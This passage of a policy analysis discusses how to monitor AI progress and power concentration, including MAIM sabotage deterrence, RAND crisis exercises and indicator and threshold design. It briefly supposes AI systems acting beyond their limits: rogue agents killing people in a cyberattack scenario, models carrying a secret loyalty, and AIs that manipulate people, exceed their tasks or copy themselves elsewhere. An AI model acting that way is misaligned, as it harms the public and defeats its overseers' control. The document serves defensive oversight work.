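Arnold, a political scientist, doubts that the United States and China could observe each other well enough. Better algorithms or ways to learn from less data may matter as much as chips, compute and data centres, which are the obvious things to count. China might alarm Washington by stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, or it might make a breakthrough without buying anything unusual. Arnold cites DeepSeek-R1, which surprised American officials, though it didn't overtake the best American models.

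Progress might also be too fast for spies to confirm. If AI could go from ordinary to overwhelming in days, each government might attack early because it expected the other to do so. This is the first-strike problem from Powell's model, but worse, because neither side would know whether power was shifting. The objection is much weaker if progress takes months, since governments would have time to check.

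Arnold's third concern is that many laboratories, some with several sites, are developing advanced AI. American laboratories have had poor security, while Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate, so China may learn more about American work than the United States learns about China's. China's open-weight models partly offset this advantage. If the largest training runs still need huge data centres, rivals can focus on monitoring those, but monitoring would become harder if developers could spread the work over many small sites.

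Spying could cause escalation. An agent who can check a laboratory's progress can often steal its methods too, and the victim can't easily tell which the agent came to do. Both governments would also have reason to hide their progress or spread false information to avoid sabotage.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated some of these problems. They want governments to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that only run consumer services, and they expect spying on a rival's project to be relatively easy. They also suggest that AI could help with verification once AI development needs less compute or fewer large sites. Arnold responds that such tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late. He still considers MAIM a useful starting point and recommends tracking more indicators and setting clear thresholds for action.

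RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr have raised further objections to MAIM. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack on an AI programme: making it likely to fail, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival. Under MAIM, a state could make sabotage fail by hiding and hardening its facilities, but its rival would then see less of the programme and might become more afraid of it. Threats of retaliation are weak if the victim can't prove who carried out a cyberattack. Only reassurance, for example through greater openness, makes observation easier.

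Openness also has limits. In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that military and civilian AI are often nearly identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies make military AI recognisable, for instance with watermarks or distinct hardware. This could help a rival distinguish a weapons system from a chatbot, but it would not help the rival judge how close a laboratory was to superintelligence.

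### What officials want when they don't know whom to blame

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises have tested how people might make decisions in an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of them, each about two hours long. The 50 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

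The scenario began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had done it. Before that, the response they wanted depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
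| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

A wrong guess about who was attacking could therefore be disastrous. If the attacker were a rogue AI, mobilising against China would alienate the country whose help the United States most needed. Participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

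They did find some "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

The exercises are only modest evidence of how real governments would act. The designers made the attacker uncertain in the story, so it isn't surprising that participants wanted to resolve that uncertainty. The story also began with deaths, whereas under MAIM officials would have to decide whether to attack a rival that had not yet harmed anyone.

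### When the people being watched change their behaviour

Staff at American blood banks presumably didn't know the KGB was interested in them, but AI companies and governments would know about many of the indicators that observers use. If sanctions or sabotage depended on those indicators, the companies and governments would have reason to change the readings. This problem is commonly known as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

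The invented coup indicator from earlier shows what happens to the numbers. Suppose half of the plotters who would have triggered it learn how to avoid doing so:

| | Before plotters adapt | After plotters adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a coup after a signal | 14% | 8% |
| Chance of a coup without a signal | 0.45% | 1.3% |

The risk in a quiet year has tripled, but the false alarm rate is unchanged. If no coup has happened since the plotters adapted, the observer cannot tell from the records that the indicator has become less reliable.

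Military forces have long hidden or faked the signs their rivals watch for. The allied fleet of 1981 used radio silence, jamming and false radar signals to avoid detection. The watched side can also distort indicators by accident. According to PFIAB, the FBI found that American agencies had given their double agents material that could suggest the United States was planning a first strike. The KGB may therefore have collected evidence that part of the American government supplied without considering how Moscow would read it.

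AI companies have similar options. The November chip rule's compute threshold gives data centre owners a reason to stay just below it. A developer could also train across several smaller sites or delay a release. Some indicators are harder to manipulate. For example, a large data centre has to release its heat wherever its owner builds it.

Being watched can also change behaviour in the way the observer wanted. If a chief executive gives up sole control of a company's models because outsiders would notice it, the warning sign disappears along with some of the danger. A fading warning sign could mean either that the risk has fallen or that the company has become better at hiding it. Telling these apart requires evidence the company doesn't control, such as an independent audit or a former employee's account.

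### When monitoring calms fears

American satellites calmed fears in 1961 because they showed fewer Soviet launchers than Americans had feared. Photographs of 200 launchers would have confirmed the missile gap. As Powell's model implies, better monitoring can prevent wars that start from a mistake, but not every war.

Those first satellite images were secret, and they reassured only the government that took them. In 1972 the two superpowers agreed not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance with arms limits, and not to hide weapons from them. Both then benefited from being watched, because each could show that it was keeping its promises.

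In a volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. By contrast, Miles Brundage sees speed itself as the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. Publishing more about existing projects would address Kreps's concern without requiring the speed that worries Brundage.

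Public data on data centres already provides some of this openness. American and Chinese officials can look at the same satellite images and challenge the same estimates without espionage. But the data could also help a saboteur choose targets. And because it covers large American sites much better than Chinese ones, Beijing probably learns more from it about American AI, for now, than Washington learns about Chinese AI.

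## How should a monitoring scheme be designed?

A monitoring scheme for AI would do better to start with the events it should warn of than with a list of things to watch. The KGB began Operation RYAN with such a list, which included blood banks and car parks. Designers of an AI scheme would instead name the events, write out the paths that lead to them and choose indicators for each path. They would then find sources, set thresholds, attach a response to each threshold and, later, check how well the scheme had worked.

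### Naming the outcomes

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". Forecasts of AI progress show how much a definition can matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that fully automate people's work.

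"Concentration" and "instability" are too broad to serve as outcomes. Narrower ones might be:

- One person or a small group uses AI to gain control of a country's government or army, and no court, legislature or board can remove them.
- A company that owns computing power refuses it to a rival, which then drops out of the leading group of developers.
- A state disables another state's AI data centre outside a war.

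Observers could probably agree afterwards on whether the data centre attack had happened, provided they knew who was responsible. They would find it harder to agree on whether the takeover had happened, so the designers would need to define "control", perhaps by listing the officials and commanders who would have to obey.

The OECD also advises designers to decide what they want to measure before looking at which data exist. Otherwise an AI monitoring scheme would probably measure mostly compute, because Epoch AI publishes so much data on it, and neglect who gives orders to a company's models.

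### Writing the paths

A path sets out the steps that would have to come before an outcome. *Combating Surprise*, a CIA-published article, builds a warning method around such steps. It draws on declassified accounts of intelligence successes and on inquiries into failures.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) applies similar thinking to the danger that governments will lose the ability to restrain AI development. He lists 15 developments that could contribute to this, such as AI chips spreading to places where nobody can track them. For each, he judges whether governments could reverse it and which of the others it would cause or worsen.

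He considers five of the 15 almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. An indicator for such a step has to give warning beforehand. Four others, such as AI companies' political influence, are reversible, so an indicator that lags behind them could still be useful. These are one researcher's judgements, but other experts could fill in the same table and compare their answers.

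The table also shows that eight of the other 14 developments would cause or worsen a refusal by states to accept international inspection. Talks about inspection are therefore worth watching, though their failure wouldn't show which of the eight caused it.

### Turning paths into indicators

For the company coup described earlier, the path and its indicators might look like this:

| Step | What outsiders might see | Possible innocent explanation |
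|---|---|---|
| AI takes over most of the company's research | Research hiring falls while progress speeds up | Earlier hires are becoming more productive |
| One person gains sole control over the AI's instructions | Safety staff and directors leave | An ordinary reorganisation |
| New models inherit a secret loyalty | Probably nothing | – |
| Armies adopt the models | Large contracts with one supplier and little outside testing | The supplier has the best product |

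The empty row is useful because it shows that public data can't cover this step. The designers would have to rely on auditors for that step or make sure the rows above it give enough warning.

Military analysts have long compiled lists of things an enemy would probably do before attacking. Grabo (2002) describes the American practice in *Anticipating Surprise*, which she first wrote as a classified textbook in the early 1970s, after about 25 years of such work.

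The analysts drew on logic, their knowledge of the enemy's military habits, and its behavior in recent crises. Crises that ended in fighting were the best guide, because the fighting confirmed that the preparations had been real. People watching AI have to rely on logic (a developer needs chips to train a much larger model) and company habits.

An AI monitoring scheme could keep a long list of indicators for reference but set thresholds for only about ten. Even a major crisis produces only a small fraction of the signs on a full list, and analysts notice fewer still. Grabo would keep even signs that nobody expects to detect, because someone might learn of them by luck. RYAN showed the danger of acting on hundreds of weak signs.

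Analysts once sorted their indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range ones, but most lists later dropped these categories. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had deployed to the border in early May, whereas the Soviet Union made all its preparations for crushing the Hungarian revolt of 1956 in a few days. Compute contracts are similarly hard to sort by lead time, because a developer may order capacity years ahead or rent a data centre that is already running.

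Grabo thought an extraordinary military build-up was often the most important sign that a state intended to attack, because states rarely pay for one without expecting to use it. This reasoning doesn't apply well to data centres, which have an obvious commercial use. A closer equivalent would be a build-up that made no commercial sense, such as an army buying far more computing power than its known programmes need.

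### Choosing sources

Some signs would be very informative but are nearly impossible to observe, while others are easy to observe but say little. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, a study for the research group Arcadia Impact, grade 12 signs on both counts. They are concerned with AI systems that escape human control, but their method would suit other dangers too. These are six of the 12:

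| Sign | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users publish conversations in which an AI disobeys or manipulates people | High | High |
| An AI does far more than its task requires | High | High |
| Network traffic flows to the companies that run leading models | Medium | High |
| An AI makes unexpected connections or copies itself elsewhere | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
| Budgets, purchases and filings show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
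| Activity continues at a pace no human could match | Medium | Low, because it is easy to mimic |

The grades are based on a literature review and 14 expert interviews. Bollinger and colleagues call their frameworks exploratory because they had no confirmed case of lost control against which to test the grades.

By the same standard, company filings on voting rights would be easy to get and valuable for detecting a takeover. Counts of hostile newspaper articles would also be easy to get, but less valuable. A list of the people who can use an unreleased model would be very valuable, but outsiders could get it only with help from the company or a regulator. A scheme should put its effort into getting that kind of access rather than adding more indicators that are easy to get but have little value.

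Sarma and colleagues rate the signals people use to judge when AGI might arrive. They rate trends in compute and investment as robust, and predictions of specific dates as weak. The ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict AGI's arrival.

They also conclude that AGI forecasting is immature. Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI's arrival, benchmarks quickly become too easy, and few independent researchers have tested the most influential models. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts' forecasts or from past predictions that had failed. A monitoring scheme should therefore rely mainly on things people can measure now.

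### How often to update, and what to record

Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. They recommend following several indicators in real time, somewhat as financial traders do, and looking for sudden breaks as well as trends.

More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others. Checking an indicator quarterly would produce at least one false alarm in about 4% of years, and checking it daily would do so in about 97%. Frequent checks make sense for things that can change overnight, such as export rules, but Epoch AI's chip data would mostly be unchanged from one day to the next.

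Grabo thought the most useful record was a chronology that lists events by the date they happened, not the date someone reported them. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates of who was using compute in December 2025 would go under the earlier date. Analysts should also enter their own side's actions, which may explain what a rival did next. Because "all crises are made up of anomalies", as Grabo puts it, the chronology also includes odd events that nobody yet understands.

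Analysts also need to distinguish a lack of danger from a lack of information. Grabo estimates that conditions are fairly normal about 95% of the time, so an analyst who always reports that nothing unusual is happening will usually be right, even without any information. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of combat troops to Cuba with missiles and tanks, and no rumour of the movement reached the West from inside the Soviet Union. Each indicator should therefore have three possible readings: passed, not passed and unknown.

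### Setting thresholds

Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessing plans. Their examples are AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both are hard to measure, because METR's tests of task length are already near their limit and there is no agreed way to calculate the share of research that AI does.

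"Trip wires" that automatically set off a strategic response should be used cautiously. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. A sensible compromise is to commit in advance to a small step, such as a review by a fixed date, and leave larger steps to judgement.

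Waiting for certainty would also be a mistake. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* uses the attack on Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that searching for an unmistakable signal can have dire consequences.

Designers can set thresholds by how many unnecessary reviews they are willing to do. Suppose a team reads ten indicators every quarter, or 40 readings a year, and can manage four unnecessary reviews in that time. It can tolerate a false alarm rate of 10%, so it could set each threshold at a level the indicator has crossed in about 10% of past quarters. This limits the number of reviews but doesn't show how many real dangers the team will catch.

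When the whole industry is growing, market shares and gaps in months between developers are more useful thresholds than fixed quantities, because a developer could pass any given number of chips without gaining on its rivals.

### Attaching a response

American analysts using indicator lists correctly forecast North Korea's attack on the South in 1950 and China's later entry into the war. When Grabo and her colleagues were discussing this record, a newcomer objected, "you couldn't have done a very good job, because no one believed you". In Grabo's view, a warning doesn't exist until it reaches a policymaker who knows that he has been warned.

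Each threshold therefore needs a named person who must respond, a deadline and a first step. For example:

| Signal | First step | What might justify more |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company cuts off a rival developer | The competition authority asks both companies for their contracts within 30 days | The rival can't find another supplier |
| A developer keeps its best model to itself | An outside auditor asks who can use it | Only a few executives can |
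| Someone attacks a data centre in peacetime | The governments involved talk before accusing anyone | Independent evidence identifies the attacker |

Sarma and colleagues also advise governments to match each policy to the evidence for it. Security measures should respond to what a model can do, even before its release. Governments can expand help for displaced workers as job losses appear, but they need to build the benefit and retraining systems beforehand, which takes years.

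### One number or a dashboard?

The scheme could combine its indicators into a composite index or show them side by side on a dashboard. The OECD notes that many people find a single number easier to interpret and that it can attract public attention to a neglected subject. It recommends ten steps for constructing one:

1. Define what the index should measure.
2. Choose the data.
3. Fill in missing values.
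4. Study how the indicators relate to one another.
5. Put them on a common scale.
6. Weight and combine them.
7. Test how much the result depends on these choices.
8. Trace the result back to the individual indicators.
9. Compare it with other measures.
10. Present it clearly.

The OECD wrote these steps for indices that compare countries. It excluded indices that track economic turning points because they require different statistical methods. Following every step could therefore produce a good ranking that gives no advance warning.

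Filling in missing values is particularly risky with AI data. Most methods assume that the size of a missing number has nothing to do with why it is missing. But an AI company may withhold a figure because it is unusually high or low, so the index should mark the figure as missing.

Weights cause trouble even when the data are complete. Suppose two developers have these scores, with 100 the most worrying:

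| | Compute | Lead in model quality | Control by a few people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| Developer B | 40 | 50 | 80 |

Changing the weights reverses their order:

| Weights | Developer A | Developer B | More worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 | 57 | B |
| 50% compute, 30% lead, 20% control | 61 | 51 | A |
| Equal, with three measures of compute | 66 | 50 | A |

In the last row, compute counts most, though nobody decided it should, because the designers included chips, spending and data centres as separate indicators when all three partly measure the same purchases. The OECD regards all weights, including equal ones, as value judgements, whatever method produces them.

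An average can also hide a dangerous change. If Developer B's control score rose from 80 to 100 while its compute score fell from 40 to 20, its equally weighted score would stay at 57. Multiplying the scores and taking the cube root, a version of another method in the handbook, makes it harder for a strength to offset a weakness. This suits a ranking of achievements, but in an index of danger a low, reassuring score can hide a high, alarming one. Developer A's score, for example, would fall from 50 to 42 under this method.

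A dashboard of ten independent indicators, each with a 5% false alarm rate, will give at least one false alarm in about 40% of periods, and readers may learn to ignore the alarms. A dashboard still seems better for warning than a single index, because whoever has to respond needs to know what changed. An annual index could help with publicity if published alongside the separate readings.

### An index of who has power over whom

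The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would track how AI changes the power that groups have over one another. Its designers start with academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. They would describe the power of one group, A, over another, B, in six dimensions:

- **Bases:** the resources A can use, such as data or money.
- **Means:** how A uses them, for example by passing a law.
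- **Scope:** which of B's actions A can affect.
- **Degree:** how much A changes the probability of each action.
- **Cost to A:** what it costs A to exert the influence.
- **Cost to B:** what it costs B to comply.

The American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June shows what recording the base, means, scope and degree of power could add. The base of the government's power was its legal authority, the means was an order, and the scope was Anthropic's choice of customers. The degree was high, since Anthropic switched off both models worldwide. An index of market shares would not have captured this exercise of power.

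The index is still a framework with no scores. Four groups have 12 one-way relationships, so scoring each relationship on six dimensions would require 72 assessments. Dividing the technology sector into ten companies, an option mentioned in the framework, would raise the number to 936.

The designers want experts to settle the details using the Delphi method, in which people answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts would first discuss whether the idea is feasible, then which groups, indicators and data to use, and stop once their answers were stable. Anonymity is important because some participants would have power over others. A Delphi process can reveal agreement among experts, but they may still be wrong.

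The designers don't want every group to have equal power, since governments, for example, should have more power than companies to make laws. Their framework would suit an annual check on whether a warning scheme monitors the right relationships, but its several rounds of questions would take too long in an emergency.

### Who should run the scheme?

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international network independent of AI developers and of any single country, with long-term funding from outside the industry. Government AI safety institutes would help it get confidential data. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

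Two cases show what can go wrong with AI benchmarks. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta submitted a specially tuned model to Arena that differed substantially from the version it released publicly. Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, also supplies much of the public data that an AI monitoring scheme would use. The scheme can still use Epoch AI's data, but it should have a second source wherever possible.

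A government could demand information that a charity can't. But a president who wanted to seize power might control the government's monitors, and a rival state might treat their work as spying. It would probably be safer for an independent group to publish the readings, with government agencies answering specific questions from confidential data.

Only AI companies can directly measure how much of their research AI is doing. Sarma and colleagues recommend that companies record how many experiments AI agents run and for how long, how much code AI writes, how often it makes mistakes, and what kinds of problems researchers give it. If companies used a common format, they could later share the results with regulators or trusted evaluators. No company wants to be the first to share them, because the figures could help competitors or attract regulation, so governments may need to arrange an agreement.

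Such records should include measured results as well as employees' opinions. In a METR trial of early 2025 AI tools, experienced programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but people may still misjudge the benefit. A rise in the share of research that is automated could also mean companies need more automation just to maintain their current pace.

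### What the new state laws will supply

Three American states have laws that will provide some of this information. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main requirements:

| State | What large developers must supply | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California | Published safety frameworks, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
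| New York | Published safety frameworks, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Similar information, plus annual independent audits | Early 2027, with audits from 2028 |

California's law also protects whistleblowers, who may be the only source of information on steps that leave no public record. As enacted in 2025, it requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which could include unreleased ones. But the law exempts these summaries and the incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders will have to rely on the office's anonymised annual reports.

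These laws deal with safety and contain little about concentration. The reports they require won't show whether a cloud company is favouring its own models or how many people can direct a developer's AI systems. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, under 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the law covers, so some companies may report as little as they can.

Reported incidents may rise in early 2027 simply because New York's law is taking effect. The scheme should count reports under each law separately. Otherwise, analysts could mistake the effect of a new reporting requirement for an increase in danger.

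### Scoring the scheme

Each year the people running the scheme should publish how often each indicator passed its threshold, what the reviews found and which important events came without a signal. They should change thresholds only on fixed dates and give their reasons. Otherwise they could move a threshold to avoid an inconvenient warning.

Forecasts of events 6 to 24 months away would provide faster feedback, and Sarma and colleagues recommend holding tournaments for them. In one experiment they describe, from 2021 to 2023, AI did far better on a mathematics test than either AI experts or superforecasters had expected. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their forecasts, but superforecasters were still underestimating progress. A monitoring team should therefore record which members forecast well on which kinds of question.

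Old records can become valuable again. Grabo recalls that for ten years hardly anyone asked for studies of the Soviet reaction to the 1956 Hungarian revolt, until the crisis over Czechoslovakia in 1968. She recommends keeping what analysts wrote at the time as well as a record of what happened, so that others can learn from the analysts' mistakes.

### An illustrative scheme for December 2026

The table below shows how a small scheme might look. Its thresholds are rough, untested judgements. "None found" means that no such event appears in the public accounts used here.

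| Indicator | Source | Update | Threshold | Main weakness | Reading, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest hyperscalers' share of AI compute | Epoch AI | Quarterly | 75% | Counts rented chips as the owner's | **Not passed:** 71%, but for the end of 2025 |
| Leading developer's lead over the next | Epoch AI | Monthly | 6 months | Misses unreleased models | **Not passed:** under 1 month in August |
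| Open-weight models' lag in hacking | Epoch AI, AISI | Quarterly | Under 3 or over 12 months | Varies between tests | **Not passed:** 6–7 months in October |
| Leading developers holding back models | Company statements | Weekly | Any general pause in releases | The reason may be safety | **Passed:** Anthropic, 30 November |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Companies, METR | Quarterly | 50% | No agreed measure | **Unknown** |
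| Control of Anthropic | Company filings | At each filing | Fewer than five founders left, or a weaker trust | Doesn't show who instructs the models | **Not passed:** seven founders, and four of five trustee seats filled |
| Suppliers cutting off rival developers | Filings, news reports | Monthly | One case | Companies can keep disputes private | **Not passed:** none found |
| New export controls | Official rules | Weekly | Over 10% of a rival's compute at risk | Enforcement may be weak | **Passed:** over a third of China's, by the November rule |
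| Peacetime attacks on data centres | News reports, official statements | Daily | One attack by a state | Attackers can hide | **Not passed:** none found, as Iran's attacks came during a war |
| US–China AI safety channel | Official statements | Monthly | No named officials or test call within six months | Both sides may use it secretly | **Not yet due:** agreed in September |

The lag in hacking ability has an upper and a lower threshold because a longer lag would leave the strongest abilities with fewer companies, while a shorter one would give defenders less time.

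The two thresholds that have been passed concern different dangers, so passing one is not evidence for the other. Reviewers of Anthropic's pause would check who inside the company can still use its unreleased models, and whether they are using them to extend its lead. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model, which makes a secret push for dominance less likely. Reviewers of the export rule would estimate how much computing power Chinese developers are losing, then repeat the estimate after February's licensing deadline.
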